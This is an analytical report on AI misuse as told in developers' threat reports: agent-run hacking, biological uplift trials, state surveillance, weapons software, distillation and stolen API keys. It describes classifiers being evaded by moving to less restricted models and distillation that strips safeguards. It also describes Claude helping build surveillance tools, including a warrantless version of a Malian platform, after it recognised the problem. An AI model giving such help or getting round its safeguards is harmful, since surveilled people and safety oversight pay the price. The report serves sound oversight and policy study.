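Most of the AI's tasks, such as trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data, were mundane compared with the severe scenarios in developers' safety frameworks. The search for unknown flaws was the exception. It was more advanced than anything in the 2025 threat reports, and developers had specifically identified it as a threat in those frameworks.

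AI-assisted hacking changed most in how independently the AI worked. GTG-1002's operators approved each main step in 2025, but in 2026 several groups let agents carry out whole stages of their attacks against many victims at once, sometimes for days. People still chose most of the targets and decided how to profit from the results.

AI most clearly helped attackers work faster and let one person handle more victims. It may also have given the hacktivist and the students new abilities, since the hacktivist built alone what would normally take a team, and the students found flaws at an unusual rate.

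Harm grew more in breadth than in severity. A single breach could expose thousands of organisations. The hacktivist's database put people at risk for their political views, a harm that financial thresholds don't measure. Neither company published an estimate of the victims' total losses.

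## What do the reports show about biological weapons?

Biological weapons were the main threat in developers' safety frameworks, but the first threat report with biological cases seems to have appeared only in September 2026, more than two and a half years after OpenAI began publishing such reports. In it, Anthropic described five scientists or groups of scientists whose research could lead to medicines or to weapons, whereas the companies had mainly feared that untrained people would make a known weapon. In the largest laboratory test of that risk, AI gave novices modest help at most, though the test used models from mid-2025.

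### Stronger safeguards before any published case

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that, to its knowledge, no private company had yet publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of published evidence doesn't show that nobody tried, because companies have good reason to keep such cases quiet. A detailed account could encourage others, and Anthropic withheld details of its main biological threat models in 2025 for the same reason.

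The companies strengthened their safeguards long before they published a case. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them, though it didn't know whether it had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic added in a shorter announcement that it wanted to test and refine the safeguards before they became necessary.

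The main safeguard was a classifier, which at first covered only biological weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that making a weapon takes many difficult steps, and that AI would help mainly through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed the classifier to block extended help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions.

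OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, said the company would treat its new agent as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

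Some of OpenAI's evidence already suggested that people with some scientific training would gain more than novices. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse harmful requests. They expected it to be particularly useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

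### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

Six weeks before Anthropic published its cases, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make biological weapons or poisons. The newspaper's sources included current and former OpenAI employees, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The Decoder reported that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. Outside experts who read the conversations found some answers worryingly accurate, according to DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and detects and blocks attempts to obtain dangerous biological information.

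These users resemble the feared novice more than anyone in the threat reports does. But OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions concerned poisons, which usually threaten far fewer people than a contagious disease. One user who asked about a toxin also mentioned killing their parents, Mediafax reported, citing the *Journal*. People had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and it was unclear how many wanted a weapon and how many were testing the chatbots.

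OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't alert the authorities, and no American law required it to. The public learned of the bans from a newspaper rather than a threat report. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would make developers report such incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, though employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release.

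### Did AI help novices in a laboratory?

Someone with correct answers from a chatbot would still have to do difficult laboratory work to make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

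Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The researchers assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller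 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A novice with a 10 percent chance of success without AI would therefore have about a 14 percent chance with it, and plausibly anywhere from 7 to 26 percent. AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

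The trial was too small to establish whether AI improved the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

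AI gave good instructions for routine procedures such as growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can check a suggestion and fit it into their own work.

Participants could use Opus 4 throughout the trial and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, both without safety classifiers. The trial included some of the models that had just led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. Its results suggest that the companies took these precautions before AI could greatly help a novice in the laboratory. The results are much weaker evidence about models released in 2026.

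AI helped novices far more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concluded that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Other laboratory trials have been very small. Two from 2025, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), had eight and ten participants.

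Little comparable evidence exists for newer models. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either its new model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial is weak evidence either way, because the sample was small, the results included a significant outlier and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

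### Anthropic's five cases

The people in Anthropic's cases from September 2026 had far more training. All were working scientists, and at least four of the five projects had links to a state. Anthropic withheld most of the technical details and the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, at a military research institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
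| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application | Didn't block it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them | Helped develop both | Let most of the work through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Let most of the work through |

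The chikungunya project was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application in May 2026. Investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists working in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

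Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform began using other companies' less restrictive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they were designed to cover. That may be true of the requests they blocked, but Claude still gave editorial help with documents from the chikungunya project, and the scientists could get answers elsewhere.

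The bird flu case is better evidence that the classifiers worked. This kind of bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between humans. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. The project was at a very early stage, though the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

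In the smallpox-related case, Opus 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application was only a plan, but it contained a good deal of scientific thinking. The state-associated laboratory already had high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses. The project's stated aim was to understand the genes that disable an immune response, and it included weakening a virus by removing one of them. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to disable the immune response.

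Both toxin projects had largely medical aims. The venom research was meant to lead to painkillers and antidepressants, but it also covered molecules that can paralyse. In the other project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague in the quarterly reports. The vagueness could be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists also hide details from competitors. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for the research.

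### Ordinary science, dual-use science and intent

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it called adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could be used for good or harm. Anthropic didn't say how many had this potential.

The sweep gives some idea of how these institutions use Claude, but it can't show whether scientists pose a bigger danger than amateurs. Anthropic looked for people linked to certain states, so it found scientists who work for those states and would have missed a lone amateur, whatever they were asking. The sweep also can't show whether dual-use research is more common in these countries, because Anthropic published no comparison with laboratories elsewhere.

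Anthropic did "not assert" that the scientists in the five cases "intended harm". It saw the cases as evidence that significant dual-use research is under way, that state actors of concern are associated with it, and that these actors routinely get around Anthropic's restrictions, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests something more alarming. "Possible" is accurate, but Anthropic hadn't established that anyone was trying to build a weapon, and its classifiers let much of the work through.

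Scientists may not know what their research is for. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A modern researcher could likewise use Claude in good faith while a superior planned a weapon. But this argument has a serious weakness, because it makes even innocent behaviour consistent with a weapons programme. An honest vaccine researcher and an unwitting weapons researcher might send Claude the same questions. Links to a military institute are a reason to investigate further, but armed forces also fund vaccines and other defences against disease.

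### Why a filter for novices fits experts poorly

All three companies had at some point written a threshold that covered help for experts or state programmes. But the first protections they activated were aimed at novices, and one of Anthropic's risk reports still lists the production of known weapons first among its chemical and biological threat models.

A filter meant to stop novices has fairly clear targets. The dangerous agents are already known, and someone who asks for help with every stage of making a weapon usually reveals their purpose, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask. Anthropic's classifier therefore screens for content related to known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

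Anthropic wrote that its classifiers let the two toxin projects through "by design", because it had built them to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. A scientist who redesigns a toxin may be working on a molecule that nobody has classified as a weapon. Each request may look like ordinary pharmaceutical research, and the scientist already has the skills to combine the answers.

A stricter filter would block a lot of useful science. In an invented example, 10,000 researchers use a model to study toxins, and ten of them are working towards a weapon. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the dangerous researchers and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the rest would stop nine of the ten, along with 999 honest scientists, or 111 for each dangerous one. The real ratio is unknown, and the classifier would probably do worse because the two groups ask such similar questions.

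Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It would verify who the users are and where they work, and keep enough data to detect misuse. It had already put broader restrictions on Claude Fable 5, because it could no longer be sure that its newest models wouldn't help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

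Checking identities suits this problem better than filtering individual questions, but it also has limits. The bird flu researcher already had what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and a state programme can give its scientists respectable employers. Independent researchers and small laboratories would find it harder to prove they are trustworthy. One company's checks also cannot stop scientists from using a less restrictive model.

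### Biological misuse on the five points

The people in Anthropic's cases were more skilled than the novices the companies mainly planned for. They were more like the experts and state programmes that the frameworks' higher thresholds cover, though Anthropic didn't establish that any of them wanted a weapon. The ChatGPT users in the Journal's report were more like the novices, but many may only have been curious.

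Much of Claude's work was mundane, such as editing text and analysing data. But Claude also drafted the smallpox-related proposal and helped redesign toxins, which were more advanced tasks than explaining how to make a known weapon.

The models worked far less independently than in the hacking cases. Opus 5 drafted a whole proposal in an hour, but people ran the projects and would have had to do the laboratory work. None of the cases came close to the worst scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, in which a model with tools does everything.

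Anthropic described uplift that ranged from organising documents to speeding up research, but published no measurements. The scientists were already trained, so Claude probably saved them time more often than it gave them a new ability. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI helped novices only modestly in the laboratory in 2025.

Anthropic reported no biological attack or finished weapon, so the observed harm was far less severe than the harm the frameworks were designed to prevent. But research of this kind can contribute to a weapon years later, and an outside observer might see nothing unusual until then.

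## Which observed misuse had no place in the frameworks?

OpenAI and Anthropic also caught people using their models to spy on dissidents, write software for missiles and train rival models (known as distillation), sometimes through stolen accounts. The safety frameworks set no threshold for any of this, but the companies had foreseen most of it and dealt with it through usage policies and account security. Distillation comes closest to a real gap in the frameworks, because a copied model can keep dangerous abilities while losing the safeguards that a framework requires.

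The thresholds listed in Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* cover chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework adds hacking, nuclear and radiological threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Surveillance, conventional weapons, distillation and stolen access appear on neither list. OpenAI's severity threshold would also exclude every case described here.

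### Surveillance: from sales pitches to a national system

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that governments would use AI to sift data on their own citizens. OpenAI described a tool for this kind of work in February 2025, in an early threat report case it named "Peer Review". Chinese-speaking users had ChatGPT write what looked like sales pitches for software that monitored social media. According to the pitches, the software looked for calls to join human rights protests and sent its findings to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify any of this.

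One user also had ChatGPT correct the tool's code. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. Closing the accounts therefore ended the help the group was getting with copywriting and programming, but if the tool worked at all, it probably kept working.

In the operations that Anthropic stopped between January and July 2026, Claude did more of the surveillance itself. One Chinese operator used it to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each file had a section for anything that could give officials leverage over the person. Anthropic wrote that this work once took many teams of analysts, and that a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month.

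Another operation targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, who had joined Syria's new army. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude turned them into profiles of people who might agree to inform on the Uyghurs' units. Claude noted who was short of money, and the operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude then wrote the first messages to them in Syrian Arabic, a language the operator didn't know, and translated the replies as they arrived. This gave the operator a new ability, although a Chinese intelligence service could presumably have found an Arabic speaker.

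Local security bodies in China used Claude for more routine work. A city's cyber police unit automated its daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and wrote a manual so that colleagues could use AI the same way.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a Firefox add-on that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected people's identities from social networks.

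The largest system was in Mali, where one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. This person designed it to cover all three of the country's mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards in total. The platform collected call records, text messages and voice calls, and could recognise a speaker's voice even after a change of SIM card. An intelligence officer could enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. The software didn't require a court order, though Malian law does for some of these records.

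The number of SIM cards overstates the number of people, since many people own several. Anthropic didn't report how many dossiers the service had produced or whether anyone had gone to prison because of one. But Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, so the risk to people in the database is real. Anthropic's ban came too late to prevent it, because the platform runs on the service's own computers with locally installed models and no longer needs Claude.

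### What Claude refused and what it did

Claude turned down some of the most openly repressive requests in these cases.

| Case | What Claude refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation; creating fake personas on a large scale | Profiles, recruitment messages and live translation |
| Chinese local security bodies | A weekly report on suppressing unrest, at first | Guidance, on a later attempt, that named ten private citizens for "control"; daily briefings on activists |
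| Iranian units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software |
| Mali | No refusal reported | Most of the engineering |

"Control" included stopping people from filing complaints, summoning them for coercive interviews and closely watching their movements. Claude recognised the problem in this case but helped anyway. In another of the Chinese cases, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

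Claude was generally better at refusing requests that stated a malicious purpose than at refusing to build the tools for it. Another Iranian user, who was developing spyware to use against people in Iran, made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. It refused less reliably when the user asked for smaller pieces of the same project. This is understandable for a browser add-on or a login page, which look much the same whoever asks for them. Claude's work on the Malian platform is harder to excuse, because the consultant asked for a version without the warrant requirement and Claude provided it.

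The companies' rules prohibited all of this conduct. OpenAI's "Peer Review" report stated that the company's policies prohibit unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including by governments. Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update* confirmed existing restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* specified that users must not have agents monitor people without their consent. The companies had foreseen surveillance and banned it, but they had difficulty enforcing the ban.

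### Six weapons cases

Conventional weapons have a similar history. The 2018 forecast discussed armed drones, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covered help with weapons in 2023. But Anthropic described weapons developers as a new category of threat actor, identified only since November 2025. Governments and United Nations panels had usually discovered weapons programmes, often by examining recovered hardware. A model's developer may now discover a programme while its engineers are still writing the software.

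| Place | What the users worked on | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, plus two missile programmes | A test launch that apparently failed |
| Russia | A swarm of explosive drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | A draft specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| China | Software for jamming radar and attacking air defences | Twelve versions of a suite with about 16 modules |
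| Russia | Buying goods with both civilian and military uses | Requests to suppliers and plans to avoid European export controls |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

The Yemeni group came closest to a usable weapon. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code. Within hours of test-firing the guided rocket, the group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Another of its programmes was a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic had no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. However, the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude, so it could continue its work after the ban.

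The Russian drone developers were probably freelancers, since eight of their nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. They claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't confirm this. They intended a small model on board each drone to choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. That would make the drone highly autonomous, but Claude's own role was to help people write the software.

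The user behind the Chinese jamming software was apparently a defence researcher with links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Halfway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. The software ranked the targets and planned how to divide jamming flights among them over several days. Anthropic didn't report that any military unit had adopted it.

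The purchasing case shows why this misuse can be hard to spot. A Moscow procurement manager asked for price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which honest buyers also need. The intent was clear only from other documents, such as briefings in which the manager told a director how to get around European controls. One of the projects was a hospital for Russia's National Guard.

In the four cases that involved building weapons or their software, the users already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude seems to have replaced programmers and shortened paperwork. Nobody published an estimate of the time saved. The failed launch doesn't show how much Claude helped, because Anthropic didn't report whether Claude's code, the rocket or something else caused the failure.

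### Tests without a threshold

On the day it published these cases, Anthropic also released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). It tested the company's models on working out where people are from fragments of information and on engineering tasks, such as designing a drone that can hit a moving target. On some tasks, the models did what only a small number of highly trained experts could do before.

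The first kind of task resembles another case from the same month's threat report, in which an Iranian user had Claude use public information to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. The material included personnel names taken from photo captions. The results make it more plausible that Claude was useful to this user and to the weapons developers. But they come from simulated tasks, so they don't show how much Claude helped any of them.

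Anthropic's tests also show that the risk from conventional weapons is at least partly measurable. That removes one possible reason for leaving it out of a safety framework, since OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure. The requirements that the harm be severe and new are harder to meet. Armies had guided rockets and explosive drones long before 2021, and a single rocket rarely kills thousands of people. The harm might meet both requirements if a small group gained a large arsenal with AI's help, but none of the six cases came near that.

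Anthropic recently introduced classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. These resemble the protection that a framework requires for biological weapons, but Anthropic's published thresholds don't currently include conventional weapons.

### Distillation by rival companies

In illicit distillation, the wrongdoer wants to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, not to get help with some other crime. OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025, and Google covered it in its threat reporting in February 2026.

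By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them. The daily averages here assume that each campaign ran throughout the stated period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
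| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are misleading on their own because they cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as much traffic per day.

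Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators wanted the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, because training on it teaches another model how to approach a problem. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen model and also used Claude to help build its training systems.

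These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic can count and read the requests, so its evidence for the scale is reasonably good if it identified the senders correctly, and it said it had high confidence that it did. It has less direct evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards, and it gave outsiders little means of checking that those answers were used to train particular versions of Qwen. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much Qwen improved.

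Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. The requests contained information that only those customers were likely to have. One user, probably linked to China's army, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model when he uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's behaviour. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, Chinese and Russian security work reached an American company because a Chinese supplier forwarded it without telling its customers.

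### Why distillation matters to the frameworks

A capability threshold would suit distillation poorly, because any model good enough to sell is worth copying and the danger doesn't begin at a particular level of ability. The frameworks do require security against theft of a model, but someone can distil a model from its outputs without stealing the weights. Anthropic handles distillation with classifiers, account bans and changes to how much of Claude's reasoning users can see.

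Distillation can defeat the purpose of a safety framework. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help a novice make a known weapon, and adds a classifier that blocks such requests. A rival that trains on the model's answers may acquire some of the underlying ability without the classifier. Anthropic reported from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The company gave no measurements, so the size of this effect is unclear.

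Zhipu's campaign suggests that existing safeguards offer some protection. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company tried to collect hacking solutions from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's cyber safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered their protections weaker. Safeguards on one model can therefore shift misuse to less protected models, including those of other developers.

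### Stolen keys and the market for access

All these cases ended with a ban, which is only useful if the user can't easily get another account. Chinese AI companies and many other banned or excluded users can buy access from proxy services ("transfer stations"). These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense.

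When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little.

Some resellers of access to Claude also sell records of what their customers asked. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought from such sellers. It also reported that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training, which would explain why it sold its competitors' models and not its own.

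Ordinary criminals also use stolen keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took one from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a non-profit organisation. A key's owner may have to pay for the criminals' requests, which can at first look like the owner's.

Banned users also sometimes return under new names. OpenAI noticed this on its platform and tipped off Anthropic, whose investigators then found the Kenyan influence operation among Claude's users. Without the tip, each company would have seen only the activity on its own platform.

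Fake accounts and stolen passwords are much older than chatbots, so developers must have foreseen them. They treat them as an account security problem, and Anthropic can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. But the frameworks increasingly depend on account security. Anthropic wants to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified scientists, and that restriction only works if the scientists' accounts are secure.

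### What Anthropic changed in October 2026

Anthropic responded to the weapons and surveillance cases by writing more detailed rules. It already had a weapons ban, and La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that people had tried to use its models to create weapons guidance and control software.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, now explicitly bans software and components for testing or operating weapons, including those for targeting and fire control. It also bans arming drones, vehicles or other unmanned machines. The Yemeni rocket software and the Russian drone swarm would break these rules.

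The policy prohibits tracking people without their consent, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier. It also prohibits building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance, which closely matches the Malian consultant's work. Users may not use Claude to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge. The policy still allows journalism, legal research, and fraud checks that customers have agreed to. It also prohibits unauthorised distillation and resale, and using another account to return after a ban.

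Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. It doesn't specify which of the weapons or surveillance bans such a contract could relax.

Clearer wording is unlikely to deter a missile engineer who already hides his work from Anthropic. It should be more useful to legitimate companies. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) pointed out that they can be responsible for what their customers do with a product built on Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic also clarified that Claude is off limits to certain organisations controlled from unsupported regions. That removes an argument a shell company might have made, but Anthropic still has to find out who owns the company.

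### The four kinds on the five points

The frameworks contain no scenario for these harms, so they can only be compared with the early forecasts and the general severity bar. Surveillance largely matched the forecast in the 2018 paper, except that single operators did the work of whole departments. In weapons work, the tasks people attempted were more advanced than the results they achieved. Distillation used ordinary methods on an unusually large scale. Stolen access was an ordinary crime, but it made the other three harms harder to stop.

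| Point | Surveillance | Conventional weapons | Distillation | Stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it | State bodies, contractors and a lone consultant | Trained engineers, researchers and a buyer | Rival AI companies, according to Anthropic | Resellers, criminals and banned users |
| Task of the AI | Files, translation and software | Guidance and targeting software; paperwork | Answering questions in bulk | None in the theft itself; afterwards, whatever the user wanted |
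| Work without a human | Automated daily reports; people chose the targets | Several copies shared the coding under human direction | Automated collection, run by people | Depended on the later use |
| Uplift | Far fewer staff; for one operator, a new language | Probably faster programming; no measurement | Possibly large for the rival model; not shown publicly | Restored help that a ban had removed |
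| Harm | A serious threat to people's liberty, with no count of victims | No working weapon reported | Exposed customer data and abilities copied without safeguards | Costs for the keys' owners and attacks on others |

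## How far can the reports be trusted and compared?

The threat reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happened, but poor evidence of how common they are. Outsiders can check publicly visible results, such as a fake article or a hacked hotel network, but they can rarely check what the AI did because only the developer has the conversations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also monitor different things and choose their cases differently, so their reports would differ somewhat even if the misuse were the same.

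### What each company sees

The table compares the three companies' methods, as far as their reports reveal them.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Use of its own models, plus the open web and partners' information | Use of Gemini, plus break-ins it investigates and hackers' tools it finds elsewhere | Use of Claude, plus the open web and partners' information |
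| What starts an investigation | Suspicious posts, tips, returning users | Activity on Gemini, break-ins, malware, exposed servers | Automated detection, enforcement staff, partners, public information |
| Choice of cases | Examples of how malicious users typically combine AI with older tools | Trends among hackers, with examples | The most notable and novel cases |
| Totals | Over 40 networks by October 2025; often no number of accounts | Numbers of countries and state-backed groups in January 2025 | 832 accounts in one study of hacking; no wider figures in the September 2026 report |
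| How it judges uplift | Mostly against publicly available information | Mostly by whether hackers gained new capabilities or just worked faster | By speed, scale and depth, and by what users seemed able to do alone |
| Technical evidence | Screenshots, names of fake outlets, tables of techniques | Descriptions of named malware | No technical traces in November 2025; some in September 2026 |

Google has the widest view of misuse. For its May 2026 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on activity on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google unit that organisations call in after a cyberattack. That let it report the zero-day exploit that a model other than Gemini had probably helped to write, though it had to infer the AI's role from the code.

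OpenAI and Anthropic can read what users asked their models for, but often can't see what those users did with the answers. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, doesn't identify which company's model made the operation's TikTok videos.

Where an investigation starts also affects what investigators find. Those who start from a break-in will find attacks that worked, while those who start from an account will also find plans that came to nothing. The hackers in Google's cases may therefore look more successful than those in other companies' cases, even if they are equally skilled.

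Investigators are also more likely to find known groups than new ones, because they can draw on earlier reporting. In May 2024, OpenAI partly credited its first influence cases to years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year malicious users would run models on their own computers, where developers couldn't watch them. His prediction was too early, since Anthropic and OpenAI were still catching spies and propagandists in autumn 2026, but some users had already moved part of their work to local models. The surveillance platform in Mali ran on them, and OpenAI reported that the Chinese police's "cyber special operations" used them too. If the most careful users switch to local models first, developers' threat reports will increasingly describe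 the careless ones.

### One set of hackers, two reports

Anthropic warned that its September 2026 cases weren't typical, whereas OpenAI presented its February 2026 cases as examples of how malicious users typically combine AI with other tools. This difference alone could make the two companies' reports very different.

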